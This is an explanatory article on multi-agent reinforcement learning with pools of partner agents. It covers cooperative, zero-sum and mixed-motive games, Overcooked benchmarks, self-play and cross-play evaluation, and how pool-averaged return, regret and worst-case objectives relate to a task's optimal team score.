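# Training AI agents against pools of cooperative opponents: objectives and risks

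## Agents, partners and training pools

Training against a pool of partners is a method in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents learning by trial and error while interacting with one another. A developer who wants an agent to drive in traffic or share a kitchen with strangers cannot train it with every stranger it will meet, so the developer usually trains it with a pool of substitute partners. The agent practises with them in turn, and training reinforces behaviour that earns a high average score. The behaviour it learns depends on the scoring rule and on which partners are in the pool.

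An agent here is any system that observes its situation and picks actions, such as a simulated cook or a language model that operates software. Its policy is the rule that uses what the agent has observed so far to give the next action, or a probability for each possible action. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards in one episode (a single run of the task, such as one game). In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and the training algorithm raises the expected return by making the actions that led to high returns more probable, without anyone telling the agent which action was right. Two policies with the same expected return therefore count as equally good in training, however differently they behave.

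An action that earns a high reward alongside one agent can earn a low reward alongside another. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that the behaviour of other agents is part of each agent's environment. Their test suite, Melting Pot, contains games for two to sixteen players and separates the focal agents, which are being tested, from a background population that fills the remaining places. Here, the focal agent is the one being trained or tested. A partner is any other agent it meets, friendly or not, and a pool is the set of partners used in training, together with the probability of meeting each.

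If the partners' policies stay fixed, the focal agent still faces a single-agent learning problem. It can learn how its partners behave much as it learns where the walls of a maze are. Its goal is to learn a best response, which is a policy that earns the highest possible return with a given partner or pool. If the partners also learn, the best response can change as their policies change. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) focuses on this difficulty. Pool training usually avoids it by freezing the partners' policies. A frozen partner can still react to what the focal agent just did, because a fixed policy can take the focal agent's recent actions into account.

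### Three kinds of game

Games differ in how much the players' interests align. In the smallest games, two players choose simultaneously between two actions each, so a table with four cells shows every outcome. The focal agent picks the row and the partner picks the column. The focal agent's reward is listed first in each cell.

In a shared-goal task all agents receive the same reward. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers, and both earn a point if they pulled the same one:

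| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right lever | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players in a cooperative game can fail even though neither gains from the other's loss. They need a convention, which is one of several equally good ways of coordinating that works only if everyone follows it, like driving on the left. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and receive a reward of 1 only if they choose the same one. Strangers who choose at random match one time in ten. If the reward for one lever drops to 0.9, that lever becomes the sensible choice for strangers because it is the only one both can single out. Guessing among the other nine would earn them 1/9, or about 0.11, on average.

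A zero-sum game turns the partner's reward around. With the same levers, let the focal agent win a point from its partner when the levers match and lose a point when they differ:

| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Right lever | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In zero-sum games such as matching pennies, chess and Go, players have no reason to cooperate, and an agent can safely overestimate its opponent. In a shared-goal task, overestimating a teammate can lower the agent's score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small examples. In the zero-sum example, an agent that expects 3 points against a competent adversary gets 7 when the adversary errs. In the shared-goal example, an agent that expects 8 points with a competent teammate gets 1 when the teammate errs.

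In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses exactly these numbers. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 4 each. The rewards alone determine what kind of game this is. If each player received the sum of the two rewards, both would get 8 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. The dilemma would then become a shared-goal task in which cooperating is always the better choice.

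### The repeated dilemma

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round, but may have one when the game is repeated, because defecting now could lose the partner's cooperation later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the repeated game famous in the 1980s with computer tournaments among strategies that collaborators had sent in. His rewards differed from the table above only for mutual cooperation, which earned 3 points, so defecting on a cooperator gained 2 extra points instead of 1.

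A few simple strategies recur throughout the literature. Always-cooperate and always-defect do what their names say, regardless of the partner. Tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. Always-cooperate is thus an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat is a reciprocator, a partner that cooperates with those who cooperate and withdraws cooperation from those who do not. Villin and colleagues let their agents play three rounds, and at that length the focal agent's totals are easy to work out:

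| Focal agent plays | Partner: always-cooperate | Partner: always-defect | Partner: tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Always-defect | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 12 | 2 | 12 |

Against tit-for-tat, always-defect scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total 5 points lower than steady cooperation would earn. The best response to tit-for-tat, which is not in the table, is to cooperate twice and defect in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate, for a total of 13. The best strategy therefore depends on the partner, and the focal agent cannot always tell which partner it has, because always-cooperate and tit-for-tat make identical moves as long as the agent keeps cooperating.

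In larger mixed-motive games, players cooperate or defect through many small actions rather than a single choice. In Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot games, players earn reward by harvesting berries, but the berries grow poorly if nobody stops harvesting to clean a polluted river.

### Overcooked

The most popular test for shared-goal tasks is Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game about a restaurant kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that over 700 papers use it to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues built the original research version. In their experiments, two cooks on a small grid have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as possible. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 steps, fill a dish and carry it to the serving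 area. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever it faces, for instance to set an onion down on a counter.

The difficulty depends mostly on the floor plan. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that have since become standard. In Cramped Room, the cooks chiefly have to avoid colliding. In Coordination Ring, they have to travel around a loop without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them all the way round, but this plan is easy to miss.

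Later groups changed the details of the task, so scores from different papers are seldom comparable. In some versions the cooks prepare tomatoes. Villin and colleagues let each cook see only part of the kitchen, and Zhang and colleagues generate new kitchens with a program and keep 100 of them for testing. Both cooks receive the same points no matter who did the work, so the return measures the team's performance, and a cook that merely keeps out of the way of a very capable partner can score well.

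### Where partners come from

The simplest partner is a script, a rule that a programmer writes. Villin and colleagues' training pool for the Prisoner's Dilemma holds nine scripts, including always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and a player that chooses at random. Scripts for richer games tend to be cruder. In a game about clearing snowdrifts, *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) uses a cooperator that always heads for the nearest drift and a defector that acts randomly but never clears a drift. With scripts, a researcher knows exactly which behaviours the focal agent has met, but they cover only the behaviours that somebody thought of.

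Partners can also be agents that have learned the game themselves. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Agents from separate runs can settle on different conventions. The researchers also kept three checkpoints, or saved copies, of each agent, from the start of training, the point where it reached half its final reward, and the end. This added a range of skill without extra training. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used five different learning algorithms to vary their partners. For the kitchen, Villin and colleagues varied the rewards instead, so that some partners learned mainly from their own score and others from the joint one.

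Partners can also be saved earlier versions of the focal agent. In Villin and colleagues' implementation of fictitious play, the focal agent trains with partners drawn at random from these versions. The pool grows during training, but all its members come from one run.

Villin and colleagues allow up to 40 million time steps of training in their kitchen experiments, and people are too slow and expensive to serve as partners for that long. Researchers therefore substitute models of human players. The usual technique is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from recorded games to predict what a person would do in each situation and then acts on its predictions. Carroll and colleagues gathered about 16 recordings of people playing together for each kitchen. Their clones sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that made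 a stuck clone take a random move. They then treated the clone as part of the environment and trained the focal agent with an ordinary single-agent method.

Language models are the newest source of partners. A written instruction can assign a model a role, such as a stubborn buyer or an obliging colleague, and the model can play it in ordinary language without any training on the game. Changing a few words of the instruction gives a different partner, although the model may not keep faithfully to its role. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used such a system as a partner for a human player in Overcooked, not as a member of a training pool. The player and the system could converse by text or speech.

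### Self-play, cross-play and held-out partners

In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. Some writers, including Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, also count play with past versions. Under this broader definition, fictitious play is a form of self-play. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but in tasks where agents share a goal, it often produces agents that coordinate well only with copies of themselves.

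Cross-play exposes this by pairing agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard calculation. A researcher runs the same training method several times with different seeds, pairs every agent with itself and with all the others, and enters the returns in a square grid. The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, and the mean of all other cells is the cross-play score. Suppose three runs on the two-lever game produce two agents that pull left and one that pulls right. Each agent matches its own copy, so the self-play score is 1. Only two of the six cells off the diagonal contain a match, so the cross-play score is 1/3. The gap of 2/3 measures how much the agents' success depended on conventions specific to one run.

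All the agents in such a grid share one training method and one implementation, which makes the test rather narrow. Wolski and colleagues examined whether agents would cooperate less well if different programmers implemented the method independently. They varied the coding details of one method on the cooperative game Yokai and found almost no difference, with a mean score of 4.85 across implementations and 4.89 within them. This is good evidence for using a single implementation, though only for one game and one method, and it doesn't establish how well the agents would cooperate with people or with agents of another design.

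Researchers address that gap by testing agents with held-out partners, which are not used in training. Strouse and colleagues tested with agents cloned from human play, self-play agents from unfamiliar runs and untrained agents that act at random, and then with 114 people recruited online. *PopGen* (2026) tests with cooks that do only part of the job, including one that plates and serves soup but never fetches an onion. Paired with this cook, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while an agent trained with a method named POPPLAY put in about five per episode.

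A held-out partner may still be fairly familiar to the agent. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Villin and colleagues drew 512 test partners from the close neighbourhood of their nine training scripts. An agent that does well with these partners has coped with variations on those it trained with, which is a weaker achievement than coping with unfamiliar partners.

### Why a teammate may be an "opponent"

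The term "cooperative opponent" is common, though it sounds contradictory. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, explain that much early work concerned competitive games such as chess, so "opponent modelling" became the name for predicting any other agent's behaviour. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues apply "opponent" to every other agent, adversarial or cooperative. *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (2021) likewise has an "ego agent" whose opponents may include collaborators. In one exercise from the Cooperative AI Foundation's course *Cooperative Agents*, the "static opponent" is a friend the player would like to go to a concert with. Other papers use "co-player", "teammate" or "background player" for much the same role.

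## What averaging reward over a pool asks of an agent

Whatever the literature calls the other agents, they enter pool training through one number: the focal agent's expected return, averaged over its possible partners. Let J(π, πⱼ) be the return the focal agent can expect when it follows policy π and its partner follows policy πⱼ. If the focal agent meets partner j with probability wⱼ, the pool-averaged objective is

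A(π) = Σⱼ wⱼ J(π, πⱼ),

a weighted average, since the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues train their kitchen agents on this formula, with a second average over floor plans.

One example is the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a pool in which always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat each appear a third of the time. Against this pool, always-cooperate averages 8.00, always-defect 8.33 and tit-for-tat 8.67. The best response to the whole pool averages 9.33. It cooperates in the first round. If the partner defected in that round, it defects from then on; otherwise it cooperates once more and defects in the last round. It earns 13 against always-cooperate, 2 against always-defect and 13 against tit-for-tat.

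### The training loop

In a larger game nobody can work out the best response by hand, so the training program approaches it by trial and error:

1. Draw a partner j from the pool with probability wⱼ.
2. Let the two agents play an episode, and record what the focal agent observed, did and earned.
3. Adjust the focal agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its policy, so that the actions in high-return episodes become more probable. Leave the partner's parameters alone.
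4. Draw again.

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) run this loop for 50 million steps per agent in kitchens with two or three cooks and add a bonus to the task reward.

The third step relies on a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected return fastest. The probability of an episode is a product of three sorts of factor: the chances built into the game, the partner's action probabilities and the focal agent's action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the focal agent's terms depend on its parameters. The gradient with partner j is therefore

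∇J(π, πⱼ) = E[ G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over episodes with that partner, G is the return of an episode, aₜ is the focal agent's action at step t and hₜ is what it has observed by then. The partner's policy has dropped out of the formula, so the program can treat the partner as a black box.

Because the wⱼ are constants, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

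∇A(π) = Σⱼ wⱼ ∇J(π, πⱼ).

An episode with a randomly drawn partner gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of this sum. Training therefore combines gradients from different partners, which can point in opposite directions. Suppose half the pool always pulls the left lever and half the right, and the focal agent pulls left with probability p. It expects p points with a left-puller and 1 − p with a right-puller. The gradients with respect to p are +1 and −1, so they cancel, and every value of p earns an average of 0.5. If left-pullers make up 60% of the pool, the average gradient is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training pushes p to 1. The agent then averages 0.6 points but earns nothing with 40% of its partners.

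The formula is valid only if the weights do not depend on what the focal agent does. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies a case where the agent's behavior affects the weights. Under the Out-For-Tat rule, an agent keeps its partner only if both just cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one. Partners who stay tend to be more cooperative than newly drawn ones, so changing the focal agent's policy also changes the mix of partners it meets. The plain average of the gradients omits this effect.

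### One environment with a hidden partner

The algebra that turns a frozen partner into part of the environment is short. Suppose the focal agent takes action a in state s while the partner takes action b, and the rules of the game then lead to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Summing over everything the partner might do gives

Pⱼ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πⱼ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

The partner's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The same sum averages the rewards, leaving an ordinary single-agent problem. Villin and colleagues use this reduction, as does *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026). If the partner reacts to the past, the state must include whatever it reacts to. For a tit-for-tat partner, that is only the focal agent's last move.

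A pool of ten partners gives ten such environments. Each episode takes place in one of them, chosen at random, and the focal agent isn't told which. Training against the pool is therefore a single-agent problem with one hidden variable, the partner's identity, which stays fixed throughout the episode.

The agent can infer the identity from what the partner does. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat the pool's weights as a prior, the probability the agent gives each partner before it has seen anything. Let Lⱼ be the probability that partner j would make exactly the moves the agent has observed, which is the product of πⱼ's probabilities for each of those moves. The probability of the whole history also contains the game's own chances and the focal agent's action probabilities, but these are the same for every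 partner and cancel. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability:

P(j | history) = wⱼ Lⱼ / Σₖ wₖ Lₖ.

Suppose the partner is equally likely to be a player that always cooperates or one that chooses each move at random. After one cooperative move, the probability that the partner always cooperates rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after three in a row it reaches 8/9. If the partner ever defects, the probability falls to zero.

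What the agent can learn about its partner also depends on its own moves. In the pool of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, a cooperative first move by the partner rules out always-defect. After that, the agent can distinguish always-cooperate from tit-for-tat only by defecting. Zintgraf and colleagues call a policy Bayes-optimal if it maximises the expected return under the prior. Such a policy gathers information only when the expected benefit outweighs the reward lost in getting it. Over three rounds, opening with a defection to test the partner is not worthwhile, because no policy that does so averages more than 9.00 points. Over five rounds, it is worthwhile. An agent averages 15.67 points if it defects first, cooperates in the second round to see whether the partner retaliates, and then exploits always-cooperate but cooperates with tit-for-tat until the last round. An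 agent that cooperates with every cooperator until the last round averages 15.33. Averaging reward over the pool can thus reward an agent for testing its partners and exploiting those that don't retaliate.

### Why the agent needs memory

A policy that uses only the current observation cannot do any of this, because the evidence about the partner comes from earlier steps. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the focal agent use its whole history, even though it assumes that the agent's partners respond only to the current state. The exact Bayesian calculation is feasible only in the smallest tasks, so developers usually give the agent a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and rely on training to fill that memory with useful information.

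An agent can learn to adapt to its partner without being told to model it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025), a focal cook decided whether its partner should prepare ingredients or serve soup, and partners varied in how fast they did each job. The only reward was for soup. Across five kitchens, a recurrent agent trained with varied partners did better with unfamiliar ones than either a memoryless agent or a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. A linear classifier could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and its accuracy improved as the episode went on. The classifier did far worse on agents that could not assign the jobs. Knowing a partner's speed was less useful to those agents, so the training reward did little to make them store it.

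Some developers add a component that explicitly models the partner. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for studying teamwork with unfamiliar partners, compared one such method, by Zintgraf and colleagues, with a standard learning algorithm. The method did clearly better in the kitchen game Overcooked, made little difference in a food-gathering game, and lowered scores in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The paper attributes the Overcooked gain to partners' complementary roles, which make the best response vary sharply with the partner. Zhang and colleagues train their agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. They found that cross-play scores dropped without this extra task.

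An agent can have access to past interactions and still fail to adapt to its partners. Jing and colleagues tested two methods that feed long interaction histories to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. With unfamiliar partners, the agents often scored below a random baseline and did not improve as they gathered experience. Both methods learn by imitating recorded actions rather than by maximising average return over a pool, so the result is stronger evidence against those methods than against pool training.

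Hiding the partner's identity can even change the behaviour an agent learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, half the time against another learning agent and half the time against a randomly generated fixed strategy. Agents that had to work out whom they were facing learned to cooperate with each other, while agents that were told at the start of each episode learned to defect. The fixed-partner algebra covers only the episodes against fixed strategies, because the other opponents were also learning.

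### The weights are a forecast

If wⱼ is the agent's prior, choosing the weights means forecasting which partners the agent will meet. Few papers defend this forecast. Wang and colleagues describe uniform sampling as the common choice in training, *JaxAHT* averages uniformly over its test partners "per common practice", and Villin and colleagues remark that researchers often neglect the prior. Unusually, Sheng and Paleja explain why they sample uniformly, saying that favouring some partners could bring extra prior knowledge into their comparison of methods.

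That is a fair reason when comparing methods, but uniform weights are still a forecast of which partners the agent will meet, and the forecast depends on how one counts partners. An agent trained on uniform draws from the checkpoints of Strouse and colleagues, for instance, practises a third of the time with partners that have learned nothing. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) object that a learned pool may contain many agents that follow an easily discovered convention and few that follow a rare one. They therefore group the agents by convention, pick a convention at random and then draw an agent from that group. They explicitly assume that a future partner is equally likely to follow any of the conventions.

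The choice of weights can change which policy is best. If always-cooperate makes up 80% of the three-strategy pool and the other two strategies make up 10% each, the best response in the three-round game is to defect every time, which earns an average of 13.0. The policy that was best under equal weights averages 11.9.

### Regret, and why it selects the same policy

A low return can mean that the focal agent played badly or that its partner was hopeless. Cooperative regret separates the two by comparing the agent with the best anyone could have done alongside that partner. Wang and colleagues define it as

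Rⱼ(π) = J(BRⱼ, πⱼ) − J(π, πⱼ),

where BRⱼ is a best response to partner j. Averaging both sides over the pool gives

Σⱼ wⱼ Rⱼ(π) = Σⱼ wⱼ J(BRⱼ, πⱼ) − A(π).

The first term on the right depends on the partners and the weights but not on π. For a fixed pool it is a constant, so average regret is that constant minus average return. Any policy that maximises average return therefore minimises average regret, and the reverse. In the three-strategy pool with equal weights, the best responses to the individual partners earn 15, 3 and 13, and the constant is 10.33:

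| Focal agent plays | Average return | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 8.00 | 2.33 |
| Always-defect | 8.33 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 8.67 | 1.67 |
| Best response to the pool | 9.33 | 1.00 |

Even the last policy has some regret. It loses a point on average because it has to find out who its partner is, and Sriraman and colleagues also note this loss for agents that adapt during play. Sometimes no policy can avoid regret. Wang and colleagues give the example of two agents that must pick different objects in a single step. If one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, any focal agent has positive regret with at least one of them.

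The proof depends on regret being a difference. *JaxAHT* instead divides an agent's return with each partner by the best response's return with that partner, so that results with strong and weak partners are comparable. Dividing by J(BRⱼ, πⱼ) has the same effect as dividing partner j's weight by it, so partners with whom even the best agent earns little get more weight. In the example above, this moves always-defect, which scores 0.846, ahead of the best response to the pool, which scores 0.844.

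Errors in the best-response figures also matter more for the ratio than for average regret. *JaxAHT* estimates most of these figures by training an agent with only the partner in question, and agents trained with a whole pool sometimes score higher than the estimate. A wrong figure shifts every policy's average regret by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. In the ratio, it changes how much weight that partner gets, which can change the ranking.

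### Average and worst case

An average allows good results with some partners to make up for bad results with others. With ten equally weighted partners, an agent can lose nearly 10 points with one and still come out ahead if it gains just over 1 point with each of the other nine. The worst-case return rules out such trades, because it counts only the partner with whom the agent does worst. Villin and colleagues trained one policy for each measure on their nine scripted players in the three-round dilemma:

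| Policy trained for | Average return | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Worst-case return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |

The first policy has the higher average return, while the second has the higher worst-case return. The second policy's worst-case return of 3.00 is the highest possible here, since no policy can earn more than 1 point a round against always-defect. It reached that return by defecting heavily. Its training had concentrated on always-defect, so it never learned how to play with a partner that cooperates, and its largest regret is nearly twice that of the first policy.

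The worst-case return is the lowest average return that any weighting of the partners could produce, because an adversary choosing the weights would put all the weight on the partner with which the agent does worst. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops this idea for single agents in uncertain environments, under the least favourable prior, and Villin and colleagues extended it to partners. Sampling difficult partners more often, as some training methods do, moves the objective from the average towards the worst case.

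Minimizing regret and maximizing return are no longer equivalent once the worst case replaces the average, because the best achievable return differs from partner to partner. If every policy scores zero with some partner, the worst-case return is zero for every policy and can't be used to choose between them. Every policy's regret with that partner is also zero, so the partner does not affect worst-case regret. Villin and colleagues recommend worst-case return where a result below some threshold is intolerable, as in surgery, and worst-case regret where the aim is never to fall far short of what was possible.

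Maximising the average guarantees the best average only for the pool and weights used in training. On Villin and colleagues' 512 held-out partners, the policy trained for the worst case also had a higher average than the policy trained for the average, 8.34 against 8.07.

### Adding a self-play term

Some developers also reward the focal agent for playing well with itself:

J(π, π) + Σⱼ J(π, πⱼ).

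*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared six training schemes in Hanabi, three of which included a self-play term in the objective. Training on only the sum of rewards across the pool, with partners that were also learning to play well with the focal agent, produced the worst coordination with unfamiliar agents. Adding the self-play term to that scheme produced the best. This is a clean comparison, though it covers only one game.

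The self-play term differs from the terms for other partners because the copy changes whenever the focal agent does. The copy therefore cannot be treated as part of a fixed environment, and the best return available with it is not constant, although the regret proof requires it to be. Villin and colleagues work around this by using slightly outdated copies, which stay fixed during an update. The term may also carry more weight in training than in the formula. With five partners it is one of six terms, but in Hui and colleagues' pseudocode for one of the schemes that include it, two of every three moves stored for the focal agent's training come from self-play.

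In a mixed-motive game, including an agent's reward from playing with a copy of itself can change which policy is best. The best response to the three-strategy pool defects in the last round, so two copies of it earn 9 points each, while two tit-for-tat players earn 12 each. When the copy counts as a fourth, equally weighted partner, tit-for-tat averages 9.50 points, compared with 9.25 for the former best response.

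## When the average recovers the task's own reward

A developer who trains an agent against a pool usually cares less about the average than about results on the task itself, such as soups delivered, cards played or programs that work. Whether a high average means good performance on the task depends partly on what counts as the task's reward. Researchers use "the task's reward" to mean at least three quantities, which can differ widely.

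### Team optimum, self-play return and solo return

The team optimum, written J*, is the highest return any team could achieve if one designer chose the policies of all its members:

J* = max J(π, π′), over all pairs of policies π and π′.

The self-play return, J(π, π), is what an agent earns when playing with copies of itself. The solo return is what an agent earns when it does the whole job alone.

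In the ten-lever game where one lever pays 0.9 and the others pay 1, J* is 1. Self-play agents earn that with their copies but fail with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues trained agents with other-play, which randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game during training so that no agent can rely on an arbitrary label. These agents pull the 0.9 lever, which lowers their self-play return to 0.9, but they earn the same amount with separately trained other-play agents.

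The gap can be much larger in Hanabi, where the top score is 25, though some deals put it out of reach. Hu and colleagues trained four variants of one learning method, which all scored between 23.93 and 24.09 in self-play. In cross-play their scores ranged from 2.52 to 22.07, so self-play scores were almost useless for predicting how well an agent would play with others. A self-play agent that scored 20.99 with agents from other runs averaged only 9.15 with 20 human players from a board-game club, while an other-play agent averaged 15.75 with them.

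The solo return is also a poor substitute. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 652 programming tasks, each requiring two new features in the same code. Either one agent wrote both features, or two copies of the model wrote one each while exchanging messages. A pair succeeded only if its merged code passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the solo rate. Pairs could in principle match the solo rate, because the agents may divide the work as they like, and one could send its instructions to the other and let it write both features.

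On other tasks, teams do better than single agents. In *TeamBench* (2026), which splits each task among agents with separate roles, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 37.8% of tasks as a team and 35.6% alone. Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points as a team, while Gemma 4 31B lost 5.6. Several models with low solo scores gained in *TeamBench*, but the weakest of the eleven models in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) lost about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate. The difference between solo and team scores evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

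### Splitting the average into three parts

For a shared-goal task, a little algebra connects the pool average to the team optimum. Let Bⱼ be the return of a best response to partner j. No pair can beat J*, so Bⱼ is at most J*. The difference J* − Bⱼ is the partner's shortfall, Sⱼ. Subtracting the focal agent's cooperative regret, Rⱼ(π), as well gives

J(π, πⱼ) = J* − Sⱼ − Rⱼ(π),

and averaging over the pool gives

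A(π) = J* − Σⱼ wⱼ Sⱼ − Σⱼ wⱼ Rⱼ(π).

J* depends only on the task, and the average shortfall depends on the task and the pool. The last term, average regret, is the only one that depends on the focal agent, so the policy that maximises average return also minimises average regret.

Suppose the best possible pair of cooks earns 200 points. The pool contains an expert, with whom a best response earns the full 200, and a slow cook, with whom nobody can earn more than 120. Best responses to the two would average 160. A focal agent that earns 180 with the expert and 110 with the slow cook averages 145, which is 55 points below the optimum. Of those points, 40 are the pool's average shortfall and 15 are the agent's regret, which is the most that more training could recover.

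Shortfall often comes from things a partner cannot do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) pairs a robot in a simulated household with a person who can handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. Anything the person tries beyond those abilities leaves the house unchanged. Only the robot can therefore put a blanket on the bed, and a plan that assigns this job to the person will fail however well the robot does its own tasks.

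A partner can also be stuck with a poor convention. Sriraman and colleagues use a game in which two players try to choose the same action out of eight, 20 times in a row. With partners that each stick to a single action, an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method scored 95.2% of the maximum when all eight actions gave the same reward, and 37.4% when they gave different rewards. No agent could have scored 100% in the second version, because most of the partners always chose an action with a lower reward than the best one. Sriraman and colleagues therefore define the optimal score as the average, across partners, of the highest score possible with each.

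Researchers can limit the shortfall by choosing which partners to include. Wang and colleagues count a partner as competent if a best response to it earns at least a threshold K, so a competent partner's shortfall is at most J* − K. They don't specify a value for K, and a low one allows partners that keep any team well below the optimum.

### When the average can reach the optimum

The average equals J* only if the shortfall and the regret are both zero for every partner the agent might meet. That is, each partner must be fully competent, meaning that some policy can reach J* with it, and a single policy must be a best response to all of them.

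The pool average trivially recovers the task's own reward if the partners do not affect the outcome. The focal agent then earns the same with every partner, so the pool average equals its solo return. The kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages comes fairly close to this case, because each cook has everything needed to make soup in its own half, although cooks who coordinate still earn more. Wang and colleagues compared several training methods there, and the best agent came from a method that teaches it to manage without help by training it with partners who try to minimise the team's return. The same method gave the worst results in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

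The average also equals the team optimum when the pool has only one fixed, fully competent partner, since the best response to that partner earns J* by definition. But this guarantee doesn't extend to other partners. An agent trained with a partner that always pulls the left lever earns the maximum in training but nothing with a partner that always pulls the right one.

With several fully competent partners, the average can reach J* if they all follow the same convention, because one best response then suits them all. It can also reach J* if their conventions differ but the agent can tell the partners apart without losing any reward, as a driver can when signs at the border show which side of the road a country uses. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy with zero regret towards every partner maximises the average whatever the weights, so in these cases a wrong forecast of who the agent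 will meet does no harm.

An agent usually wastes some moves while learning what kind of partner it has, and sometimes it loses far more. The robot in Tisnikar and colleagues' household needed up to five shared tasks to work out what its partner could do, and in a version of Overcooked its estimates still contained errors after five. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but halts for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. A partner who keeps clear can reach the optimum with it, but an agent that learns about the safety stop by triggering it has already lost the episode.

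### Two objects and two partners

Wang and colleagues' two-object task shows how far an agent can fall short of the optimal score even when every partner is fully competent. The team scores a point only if its two members take different objects. The focal agent is equally likely to be paired with a partner that always takes object 1 or one that always takes object 2.

In a single round, the agent succeeds with one partner and fails with the other whichever object it takes, so every policy averages ½. Both partners have zero shortfall, since each succeeds with someone who takes the object that partner leaves. The missing ½ is therefore all regret, even though no policy can avoid it.

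If the same pair plays ten rounds and they see each other's choices, the agent still has to guess in the first round, but after that it knows which object its partner takes and can take the other one in the remaining nine. It averages 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points out of 10. The agent still loses half a point on average because it doesn't know its partner at first, but that is now 5% of the optimum instead of 50%.

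The three meanings of task reward come apart even in this tiny task:

| | One round | Ten rounds, choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Team optimum, J* | 1 | 10 |
| Best self-play return | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Best average over the two partners | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Solo return | 0 | 0 |

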